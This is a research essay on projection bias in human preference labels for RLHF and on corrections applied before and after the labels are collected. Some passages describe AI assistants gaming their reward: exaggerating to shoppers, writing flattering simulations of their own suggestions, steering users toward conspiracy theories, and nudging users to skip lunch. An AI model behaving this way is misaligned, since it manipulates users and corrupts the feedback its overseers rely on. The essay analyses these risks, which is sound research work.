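No published study appears to have tested language models directly for projection bias. Harry and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two smaller models to answer questions for users in different psychological states. Describing any user in the prompt changed the answers, but they differed little between a distressed user and a driven one. A judge that ignored a diner's state entirely wouldn't assume that she will still be full tomorrow, but it would also fail to account for her hunger then.

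Researchers could adapt the Amsterdam snack experiment by telling a model whether a user is hungry now and whether she will be hungry tomorrow, then asking which dinner she will enjoy more tomorrow and which she would choose now. The model's answer about enjoyment should depend only on tomorrow's hunger, but its answer about choice should depend on both, because people's present hunger affects what they choose for later. If present hunger influenced both answers equally, the model would be predicting her label even when asked about her enjoyment.

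## Corrections when the judgment is collected

A developer that suspects projection bias can change when it asks for a judgment, whom it asks, or what it shows them first. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from medicine and psychology. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these changes removes projection bias from preference labels.

### Asking in the right state

Projection causes no error when the rater is already in the state that will hold when the outcome arrives. In Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's counting experiment, predictors who shared the workers' state were almost exactly right on average. Fresh predictors overestimated tired workers by about half, partly because they were unfamiliar with the task.

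For the meal plans, a good time to ask about tomorrow's dinner is six o'clock this evening, when the user is hungry but not about to eat that meal. Asking just before tomorrow's dinner would match her hunger at the meal equally well but would introduce present bias, as the second round of the Amsterdam snack experiment did.

Lasting states are harder to match, because the developer has to find people who are in them. Those people can answer very differently from people who are not. *Decision-making strategies* cites a study by Boyd and others in which people without a colostomy (a surgical opening that diverts the bowel into a bag) valued life with one at 0.80, while people who had one valued it at 0.92. In a study by Slevin and others, 10% of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy for three more months of life, compared with 42% of cancer patients. Such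 groups differ in more than their state, so projection may account for only part of these gaps.

Briefly simulating a disability for healthy raters is a poor substitute for recruiting people who have it. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that someone who reads a description of blindness may respond to the shock of going blind rather than to having been blind for years. Simulation can strengthen this mistake. In *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015) found that simulating disability made people judge disabled people as less capable, because participants experienced the early difficulties without the later adaptation. According to CU-Boulder, Silverman suggested that a better simulation would also teach good strategies for adapting. A developer can reasonably ask annotators to skip lunch so that they judge while hungry, but it should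 recruit blind raters to judge advice for blind users.

Some plans have no single right state in which to rate them. A user will follow an exercise programme, for example, on both energetic and tired days. Asking her at several times lets her errors cancel, as they did for the film-goer who forecast her enjoyment of a documentary both when tired and when rested. This works because her states when she rates the programme resemble her states when she exercises. It wouldn't work for a particular dinner, which she will eat in only one state.

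Repeated questions also require many labels. In the meal-plan example, hungry raters choose the stew 88% of the time and full raters 69%. A developer would need about 72 labels from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the shares were 60% and 55%, the developer would need about 1,500 from each. A user who is asked twice may also simply repeat her first answer.

### Waiting before asking

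A developer that can't choose the rater's state can wait for it to pass. In an early working paper on projection bias, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) suggested mandatory cooling-off periods for certain consumer decisions. Some laws delay the decision itself, like the waiting periods for marriage and divorce in many American states. Others let a customer buy at once and cancel within a set time, which helps only those who go on to cancel.

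The evidence that people use such a right comes mostly from the Chinese insurance customers studied by Chang and colleagues. Their cancellations rose by 4.0% in relative terms when pollution had fallen by one standard deviation, which is a small correction. If 2% of customers would have cancelled anyway, that is one more cancellation per 1,250 customers. We also can't tell from this result how many customers regretted the policy but kept it through inertia.

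Ownership may also discourage people from cancelling a purchase. In the mug experiments by Loewenstein and Adler, people underestimated how attached they would become to a mug. A shopper who makes the same mistake will buy too readily, thinking she can send the item back. A user who has followed a plan for a week might plausibly become reluctant to give it a low rating for a similar reason.

Delaying a rating helps only if the rater's later state is closer to the one that matters. A user who is furious with her employer should rate a draft resignation letter again the next morning, because she will be calm when she lives with the consequences. A delay of half an hour would achieve nothing for the diner who has just had lunch. Some states also keep changing. Chochinov and others measured the will to live of 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care on a 100-point scale. It fluctuated by an average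 of 30% over 12 hours and by more than 60% over 30 days. Several ratings spread over weeks would be more informative than one postponed rating for a question like that.

### Thinking about adaptation

Slow changes need a different correction, because neither a developer nor a patient can wait years for an answer. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson found that getting healthy people to think about how people adapt sometimes brought their estimates of quality of life with an illness closer to patients' estimates, but reminding them of the parts of life that the illness doesn't affect did not.

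Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, tested an adaptation exercise in an online survey of 359 people. The survey used person trade-offs, in which respondents say how many patients of one kind a programme must treat to be as worthwhile as one that treats a given number of another kind. The exercise raised the value people placed on life with paraplegia, but with p-values of 0.03 and 0.05, the increase could still be due to chance.

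McTaggart-Cowan, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding the effect of disease adaptation information on general population values*, found a similar effect for rheumatoid arthritis. According to the conference abstract *The Impact of Disease Adaptation on General Population Values*, 156 people valued three severities of the disease by rating them and by trading years of life for health. Respondents gave higher values after an exercise about how well patients cope, and younger and healthier people were the most likely to raise theirs. This is encouraging because healthy people are the furthest from the state they are judging. But respondents could also infer from the exercise which answer the researchers expected, and some may have gone along with it.

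Raising an estimate doesn't always improve it, either. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* discusses a study by Peeters and others in which patients at the onset of a disability expected more improvement than they later reported. The patients may have changed how they used the scale, so the study doesn't prove that they were too hopeful. Still, a prompt that raises every estimate by the same amount can overshoot. Adding 0.17 to the public's 0.39 for dialysis gives the patients' 0.56, but adding it to the public's 0.80 for a colostomy gives 0.97, above the patients' 0.92.

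The exercise takes little time, so a developer could easily add it to comparisons of advice about a new job or a move abroad. It has no obvious use when the bias comes from hunger or fatigue. A developer might instead ask a user who is full to recall the last time she came home hungry, but the studies of adaptation don't show whether that would work.

### Borrowing someone else's reaction

A rater can also avoid forecasting her own tastes by finding out how someone else felt in the same situation. Psychologists call this surrogation. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested it on five-minute speed dates. According to Time, each woman predicted her enjoyment from either the man's photograph and a short profile or the rating, from 1 to 100, that another woman had given her own date with him. The women predicted more accurately from the other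 woman's rating. In a second experiment, participants also predicted their response to an evaluation by their peers more accurately when they knew how someone else had reacted. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the gain in accuracy at 30 to 60%.

The samples were small, with 25 people in the analysis of the dates and 88 in the analysis of the evaluations. Gilbert and colleagues also didn't vary anyone's state. It's hard to predict a five-minute conversation from a photograph and a list of favourite films, so the women who saw them may have lacked information without projecting anything. People's own forecasts hold up better in areas they know well, as MovieLens members' did against recommenders built on other people's ratings.

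The method should work for projection bias whenever the forecasting error is larger than the difference between the two people's tastes. The full diner underestimates the stew's advantage by 1.2. A report from someone who ate both dinners when hungry would serve her better unless the stew's advantage for that person differed from its advantage for her by more than 1.2. A vegetarian would gain nothing from a meat-eater's report because their tastes differ too much.

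Raters might not use the information even if it would help them. Participants in both experiments, and independent judges, wrongly believed that the description of the event would be the better guide. But information about satisfaction does seem to affect choices between health scenarios. In *Sick but satisfied*, adding a high level of satisfaction to the description of an illness made respondents more willing to choose a longer life in poor health over a shorter one in full health. Low satisfaction had the opposite effect, except for extreme pain, which respondents may already have assumed to be miserable. Respondents' own satisfaction with life generally did not affect their choices.

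If every annotator sees that most hungry diners liked the stew, the developer's labels are no longer independent. The votes partly reflect that one fact, so the reward model learns less about people whose tastes are unusual. A developer that already has reliable ratings from hungry diners could also train the reward model on them directly.

### Imagined and simulated futures

Psychologists have also tried to improve people's own forecasts. According to a grant description on Grantome, the results have been disappointing, because the attempts either failed or worked only in limited circumstances. The applicants were seeking funding to study surrogation as an alternative, so they had some reason to be harsh.

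AI can now make an imagined future much more vivid. For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options, such as medical school and law school. Most talked for seven to ten minutes with one or more simulated versions of themselves, 30 years older. Each avatar had the participant's aged face and cloned voice, and a language model wrote its memories of having taken one of the paths. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

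| What participants saw | Change measured | With avatars | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the future with option A | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the future with option B | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Both futures | Switched to A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Both, plus a third option the system proposed | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The last two differences are statistically significant. The first two aren't at the usual 5% level, despite the abstract's claim that they are. The reported p-value for option A is 0.068. But 18.4% and 8.1% correspond to 7 of 38 people and 3 of 37, and a one-sided Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.17.

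The avatars persuaded people, at least in the last two groups, but it is much less clear that they informed them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed every avatar to describe a path that had turned out well, so an avatar's enthusiasm carried no information about which path was better. Eight of the 40 people in the last group adopted an option the system had made up. They may have discovered something they wanted, but the researchers couldn't check, because the study ended the same day and the futures were 30 years away. Participants' sense of connection to their future selves rose as much in the control group as in the others.

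A simulation of how a full user will feel when hungry might help them choose between two dinners for tomorrow, provided it described both fairly. The risk of an unfair description is greatest if the assistant in training also writes the simulation, because it would earn a higher reward for making its own suggestion sound delicious. The shop assistant trained by Liang and colleagues was similarly rewarded for exaggerating.

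### Rating after the outcome

Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes for their hindsight ratings because exposing people to real consequences raises practical and ethical problems. Their method corrected customers' false beliefs about products. Whether it could also correct projection bias depends on what the simulation contains.

The user, still full, might read, "You got home at eight, having eaten nothing since noon, and finished the salad in five minutes." This tells her what will happen and what state she will be in, but the projection formula already assumed that she knew both. She still has to judge, while full, how much a hungry person enjoys a salad, so her perceived gap stays at 0.8. Vivid details might reduce her α, but the experiments on hindsight didn't measure this. In the test with human shoppers, participants learned the outcome and gave their second rating in the same sitting,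 so their hunger or mood had little time to change.

The simulation could instead include her disappointment with the salad. That might produce the right label, but the preference behind it would come from the world model rather than from her. The developer would then need evidence that the model accurately predicts how hungry people react, which would again require ratings from hungry people. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture consequences that develop over many stages.

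Rating a real outcome avoids this problem if the user does it during the meal. An hour later she is full again and has to remember how the food tasted when she was hungry. Memory can be unreliable, as Smith and colleagues found when transplant patients recalled their lives before the operation.

In practice, most users never come back. On MovieLens, a later rating followed only about 2% of forecasts, partly because members hadn't watched the films. Users who do respond may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 80 of 100 users liked their dinner, and 10% of the satisfied users reply but 20% of the dissatisfied ones do. The developer receives eight good ratings and four bad ones, and concludes that 67% were satisfied.

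Developers also have trouble telling which output caused the result. The user may have had twenty replies from the assistant that week, a delayed train and an argument at work. She also ate only one of the two dinners, so her rating isn't the kind of comparison the Bradley–Terry model needs. A developer could assign plans at random and compare the average ratings. If one plan improved ratings by a tenth of a standard deviation, the developer would need almost 1,600 responses per plan for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer would also be giving many users a plan it suspected was worse.

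### Training raters and rewording the question

None of these methods changes how raters judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to judge in the way the learning algorithm assumes. Participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal.

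One common assumption is that people compare partial returns, the points earned within each clip. Another is that they compare regret, which measures how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones. Suppose one clip shows three moves straight towards the goal, and another shows three moves directly away from it that pick up a coin. The partial returns are −3 and −2, so the second clip is better by that measure. But it leaves the vehicle six squares further from the goal than the first. If there are no other coins, the first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 5, so the first is better by regret.

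When the interface displayed partial return or regret beside each clip, people's choices moved towards those the statistic favoured (p < 0.01 for both). This isn't practical in real training, because it requires the true reward that the developer is trying to learn. Teaching people to calculate the statistic also worked on the same task, with ten people in each group. When they had to apply it to a new task, the training still had an effect for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second task tired people out. Those in the regret group reported more trouble focusing.

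Rewording the question is an easier correction. The standard wording was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes shifted choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the task with random events, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" shifted choices significantly towards regret, although the researchers had intended it to encourage a different way of judging.

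These tests had nine or ten people per group, each labelling about 50 pairs. The statistical analysis treated the pairs as separate observations, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. Closer agreement with the assumed model also didn't guarantee a better reward model. Labels from people trained in partial return fitted the algorithm's assumption more closely than the control group's labels did, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from them.

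Everyone in these experiments learned the same fixed scoring rule, so nobody's tastes could change and projection bias couldn't arise. The work on wording is still relevant because partial return covers only what happens in the clip, while regret also depends on what can happen afterwards. Asking only about the present quality of two dinner plans would likewise remove the forecast and so prevent projection bias. But the developer would then learn only which plan is clearer or better written, rather than which dinner the user will enjoy.

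Training people to notice the bias looks less promising. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning had buyers' agents make offers for an object over five rounds, with feedback after each. The offers started too low, because agents underestimated how attached the owners were, and rose towards the most profitable level. When the researchers substituted a new object of similar value, the offers started too low again, because the agents had learned a price but not how to anticipate the owners' attachment.

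A more detailed rating form may not help either. In *Effect of Assessment Method on the Discrepancy between Judgments of Health Disorders*, Baron, Asch and colleagues asked people to rate health disorders on several attributes and combined the answers. The gap between the ratings of people with and without a disorder was, if anything, larger than before.

### Which methods have the best evidence

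Matching the rater's state to the one being predicted has the strongest support, because experimenters have varied states directly and found that predictions were accurate when the states matched. Collecting ratings during the real outcome gives the most complete match but is also the hardest to do. Adaptation exercises have the next strongest support. Researchers have found more than once that they help, though only modestly and only for illness and disability.

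Cooling-off periods rank third. Projection bias could explain the insurance cancellations, but so could salience, and Chang and colleagues didn't compare customers who had to wait with customers who didn't. There is better experimental evidence that other people's reactions improve forecasts in general, but the experiments don't show that they correct errors caused by the forecaster's state. Asking at several times is supported only by algebra, although the algebra is simple and the method needs few assumptions when a plan will be used in many states.

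Simulated outcomes rank lower against projection bias than their success against false beliefs would suggest, because raters are still in their current state when they judge them. Simulated future selves have changed decisions, but so far there is no evidence that the new decisions are better. Rater training ranks last because the experiments on preference models didn't involve changing tastes, and the buyers' agents didn't apply what they had learned to a new object.

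## Corrections after the judgment is collected

A developer that has already collected its labels can't always ask the raters again. But if it knows how strongly the raters' present tastes bias their predictions, and how they compare the options in their present state, it can infer the tastes they were trying to predict.

### Inverting the formula

The gap a rater states is a weighted average of the gap she will feel later and the gap she feels now. Solving for the later one gives

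true gap = (stated gap − α × present-state gap) / (1 − α).

In the meal-plan example, full raters state a gap of 0.8, their present-state gap is −1 and α is 0.4, so the true gap is

(0.8 + 0.4) / 0.6 = 2.

The developer first has to convert the share of votes into a gap.

Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies chance errors. The variance of the stated gap grows by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8. With 1,000 labels, the standard error rises from 0.07 to 0.11, and to 0.12 if the developer estimates the present-state gap from another 1,000 labels. This increase is small compared with the error of 1.2 that the correction removes. But the variance rises steeply with α. At 0.94, the value from the mug forecasts at Northwestern, it would grow about 280-fold.

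A wrong α does more damage than the extra variance. The table shows what the developer would recover from the same labels under different assumptions.

| α the developer assumes | Recovered gap |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 (correct) | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.60 |
| 0.6 | 3.50 |

Guessing 0.2 too low leaves an error of 0.75, but guessing 0.2 too high creates an error of 1.5, which is worse than leaving the labels alone. In this example, any guess between 0 and 0.57 improves on no correction, so an unsure developer should guess low. The correction can also add error when the rater's state is recorded wrongly. If a hungry rater with a gap of 2 is recorded as full, the correction changes the gap to 4.

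### Why labels alone can't reveal α

Each row of the table fits the votes of the raters who were full equally well. These raters may be lukewarm about the stew and have no projection bias, or they may love it when hungry and have a strong projection bias.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, since one can always posit a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour.

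Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out such contrived ones, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just acts as she does. Another is that she wants exactly what she does at each moment. And where a sensible explanation is that she pursues certain goals imperfectly, it is almost as simple to suppose that she has the opposite goals and pursues them perversely. They conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they err that no observation can supply.

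The projection formula is one such assumption, and it greatly narrows the possibilities. Suppose a developer asks hungry and full raters about dinners for both kinds of evening. With an α of 0.4, their stated gaps are as follows.

| | Will be hungry at dinner | Will be full at dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Judged while hungry | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Judged while full | 0.8 | −1.0 |

The raters whose state won't change give the true gaps, 2 and −1. Full raters give a gap 1.2 below the first, and the true gaps differ by 3, so α is 1.2/3 = 0.4. The fourth gap lets us check whether one α describes both groups. If it does, the two same-state gaps must have the same sum as the other two, and here both sums are 1. In the Amsterdam snack experiment, after converting shares to gaps, the sums are 0.22 and −0.08. The difference of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.6, so the data are consistent with a single α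 but too imprecise to test it well.

With 100 labels in each of the three cells it needs, the estimate of α has a standard error of about 0.10. The plausible range is then 0.2 to 0.6, and the table shows that the recovered gap varies widely across that range. With 1,000 labels per cell, the standard error falls to 0.03. A rating given during the meal could replace the same-state forecasts if present bias doesn't distort it.

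A developer with plenty of hungry raters doesn't need α to correct judgments about hungry evenings, since those raters already give the right answer. The estimate is useful only for prompts where the developer has no raters in the matching state. But α may differ between kinds of state, so a value measured on hunger may not hold for advice about grief.

All four numbers together still don't prove that the hungry raters are right. Someone could conclude that the stew's real advantage on a hungry evening is 0.8, as people judge it with a clear head, and that hunger makes them exaggerate it. That conclusion seems perverse for dinner but might be reasonable for a drug.

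### How much a wrong model of the rater matters

No developer will ever have a perfect model of its raters, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines this question for programs that infer rewards from people's actions.

Their first result is discouraging. For continuous actions, they prove that a person's behaviour can be as close as one likes to the assumed model, in every situation, and still lead to a badly wrong reward. The proof makes her deviate at exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset, which real biases are unlikely to do. Their second result adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Then the expected squared error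 in the reward is at most

(2/c) × (divergence between assumed and actual behaviour),

where c measures how strongly the condition holds.

Projection meets this condition as long as α is below 1 and the gaps are bounded. But c shrinks in proportion to (1 − α)², the same factor that inflates the variance of a corrected gap, so the guarantee weakens as the bias grows. A substantial error can also produce only a small divergence. The stew would get 88% of votes from accurate raters but gets 69% from full ones. The divergence between these vote shares is only 0.13, while the squared error in the gap is 1.44.

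Hong and colleagues also ran simulations in which people were short-sighted or underestimated how often a move would go wrong. They then collected demonstrations from ten people playing a Moon-landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the researchers moved their assumed model of the player from near-perfect play towards the way people really played.

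Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the numerical distance between two reward functions, which is a poor guide to whether the two lead to the same behaviour. For example, moving the gap between two dinners' rewards from 2 to 3 doesn't change which dinner is chosen, but moving it from 0.1 to −0.1 does. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. They also criticise the log-concavity condition, because Hong and colleagues don't establish how often it holds.

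The objection about distance seems right, and it matters most for close comparisons, which projection also reverses most easily. But neither paper tested preference labels, so neither shows how a reward model for a language assistant would perform.

Correcting for the wrong kind of bias can also do harm. In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating biases as noise did far more harm than the biases themselves. One of their simulated people is too short-sighted to notice a distant reward and walks to a nearby one. A program that models this person as noisily rational infers that the distant reward can't be much better. Similarly, if full raters state a gap of 0.8 because that is the gap they will feel, a correction for projection would wrongly raise it to 2.

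### Reward models that take the state as an input

A developer can avoid estimating α by recording the rater's state with each label. Metz and colleagues propose using such contextual measurements as an input to the reward model, or training separate reward models for different contexts. Their framework is conceptual, and they did not test this use of it.

In the meal-plan example, a reward model that is told whether each rater was hungry would learn a gap of 2 for hungry raters and 0.8 for full ones. When the assistant plans a dinner, the developer should enter the state the user will be in when she eats. Entering her present state would be a natural way to personalise the advice, but it would reproduce the bias, because a full user would get the plan that full raters chose.

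This method ignores the full raters when it plans for hungry evenings. A developer that knows α and the present-state gap can use everyone by putting the projection formula inside the training loss. For a rater in state s′ who judges a dinner for state s, the loss becomes

−log σ( (1 − α) × [reward gap in s] + α × [reward gap in s′] ),

where each gap is the reward of the chosen dinner minus that of the rejected one. With 500 hungry and 500 full raters, this lowers the standard error of the gap from 0.14, using the hungry raters alone, to 0.10.

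Both versions depend on accurate records of the rater's state. If a fifth of the labels recorded as hungry come from full people, a model that takes the state as an input learns 1.68 instead of 2, which is still better than the 1.30 it would learn without any record. Time of day is easy to record and can stand in for hunger, but it is probably a poor substitute for mood.

A successful correction can also lower a reward model's score on the test developers commonly use, which measures how well the model predicts labels it hasn't seen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test can't reveal a bias that the same raters introduced into both the training and test labels. On new labels from full raters, a model with the wrong gap of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.62, while a model with the true gap of 2 has a higher loss of 0.75.

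### Weighting labels by the rater's rationality

Another approach is to trust some labels less than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a factor β to the Bradley–Terry formula, which becomes σ(β × reward gap). At a β of 1 this is the usual formula, and near 0 the label has almost no influence. Developers normally use one β for all labels. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate, for each label, the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

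β = σ( k(θ − D) ).

The threshold θ determines how suspicious a label must be before it loses influence, and k determines how abruptly its influence falls. Both values were chosen by trial on a validation set.

They tested the method on two collections of questions designed to provoke errors. One such question is the Linda problem, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The researchers created the preference labels without human labellers, by pairing a correct answer with a typical biased one and marking the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of cases. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model, Mistral-7B. The table shows how often the trained model answered correctly on the larger collection, which has 2,900 test questions. Before this training, the model was right 42.4% of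 the time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Same β for all labels | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle column shows optimisation amplifying a majority. A quarter of the labels were correct, yet the trained model almost never gave correct answers. The weighted version did much better at every ratio, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed.

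The gains depended on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that it recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers had also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it was systematically wrong.

The method probably wouldn't work as well for projection bias. The Linda problem has a correct answer that a judge can find from the text. A vote for tomorrow's salad might come from a full person who is projecting or from someone who likes salad, and the text is the same in both cases. Even accurate raters in the example choose the salad 12% of the time.

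Lowering β also doesn't undo the bias. Suppose the judge gives every vote for the stew a β of 1 and every vote for the salad a β of 0.5. The reward model then learns a gap of about 1.7 from the full raters' labels. If salad votes get a β of 0.25 instead, it learns a gap of about 2.5. The true gap is 2, and the developer can't determine from the method which β would produce it.

For projection, it would be safer to weight each judgment by whether the rater's state matches the user's future state, regardless of which dinner the rater chose. Nobody would then have to decide which dinner is the biased choice. Counting each full rater's vote a quarter as much as a hungry rater's would raise the learned gap in the mixed pool from 1.30 to 1.68.

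### Looking for drift in old labels

Existing datasets seldom record the rater's state, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose using timestamps and, where available, rater identities to look for drift. Timestamps show how long a rater has been working and when she took breaks. The share of disturbing prompts among her recent tasks indicates what she has been exposed to. An auditor can then check whether a rater's choices change during a session and whether many raters' choices change at once.

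Ordinary causes can produce the same patterns, so the audit has to control for the prompt's topic, the version of the model that wrote the responses, and any change in the instructions. If the drift disappeared under these controls, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count that against their hypothesis. Their planned pilot study examines the outputs of public models because the necessary rater data are mostly proprietary.

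Drift within a session wouldn't by itself indicate projection, since a tired annotator may just prefer shorter texts. A more specific test would check whether tired annotators' choices drift more when they compare plans for a rested user's morning than when they compare summaries, as they should if the annotators project. To detect a drift of five percentage points on the plans and none on the summaries, an auditor would need about 3,000 labels from early in the session and 3,000 from late in the session for each kind of prompt, or 12,000 in all. The auditor would need more if the annotators share a shift and a vendor. Large developers probably have that many labels, but the audit works only if they assigned the prompts in random order.

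### Whose tastes count

All these corrections assume that the person who lives with the outcome is the authority on it. Hardly anyone would object to this for tomorrow's dinner, since the user expects to be hungry then and will be the one eating. The assumption is harder to defend when she would resist the change in her state.

Addiction is the clearest case. The patients on buprenorphine valued a future dose at $35 when satisfied and $60 when craving, and the correction takes $60 as the dose's true value on a day when the craving returns. One argument for this is that the craving will be real, and a plan for staying off heroin that assumes a mild one is likely to fail. Respecting the later self's preferences can also be a reason to avoid a drug. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a stressed student who takes up smoking and plans to quit at graduation, without realising how strongly she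 will then want to continue. If she foresaw what addiction would be like, she might never start.

However, people with a craving often disapprove of their own choices as they make them. Loewenstein (1996) observes in *Out of Control* that people often knowingly act against their own interest. The $60 is therefore good evidence of how much a patient will want the dose, but poor evidence that she should have it. An assistant could use the corrected figure to predict her behaviour and base its goal on what she says when calm.

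The case for trusting the later self's judgment is stronger with disability. Patients on dialysis rated life on it at 0.56, while the public rated it at 0.39. The patients know what that life is like, and the public mostly does not. The patients' ratings also don't reflect a craving that they would disown. However, people may lower their expectations to fit what is left to them, so a high rating may partly reflect resignation.

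The patients' figure makes a year of life on dialysis worth 44% more than the public's does, which favours treatments that keep patients alive. It also lowers the gain from restoring someone to full health from 0.61 to 0.44, which makes prevention and cure look less valuable. A patient can consistently say that her life is good and that she would much rather have working kidneys. Her ratings seem the better guide for advice about living with a disability, but they are less obviously the right basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

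The assumption is weakest when the AI system has changed the user's tastes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose way of evaluating outcomes depends on a "cognitive state" that an assistant's actions can alter. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but if the assistant shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first one scores −100 by his original tastes, and each later one scores +100 by his new tastes. If each moment is scored by Bob's tastes at that moment, his total score is positive from the third step, so the assistant should convert him. If only his final judgment counts, converting him is worthwhile immediately.

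Inverting the projection formula has the same weakness, because it also scores each outcome by the tastes the user will have at the time. An assistant could raise the score of its stew by advising the user to skip lunch, so that she is hungry when she eats it. Collecting ratings after the outcome doesn't help, because the user's tastes have already changed by then.

Giving authority to the earlier self also causes problems. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his present ambition would push him into years of unhappiness. And if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer collects his preferences, an assistant that followed those preferences would keep him a believer, even if he later began to doubt.

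Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find problems with all of them. Correcting for cognitive biases falls under a rule that treats one set of tastes as correct, which they consider acceptable only if the developer can defend that choice. They also propose their own rule, under which the assistant may act only if every self the person could become would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. This rule protects Bob, but it is very restrictive and in his case permits only inaction.

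The rule would be absurd if applied literally to dinner. If the user would otherwise eat the salad, her earlier self, who is full, could veto the stew she will want when she comes home hungry. The developer would have to decide that a passing appetite doesn't count as a separate self, and then decide whether a craving or a new conviction does.
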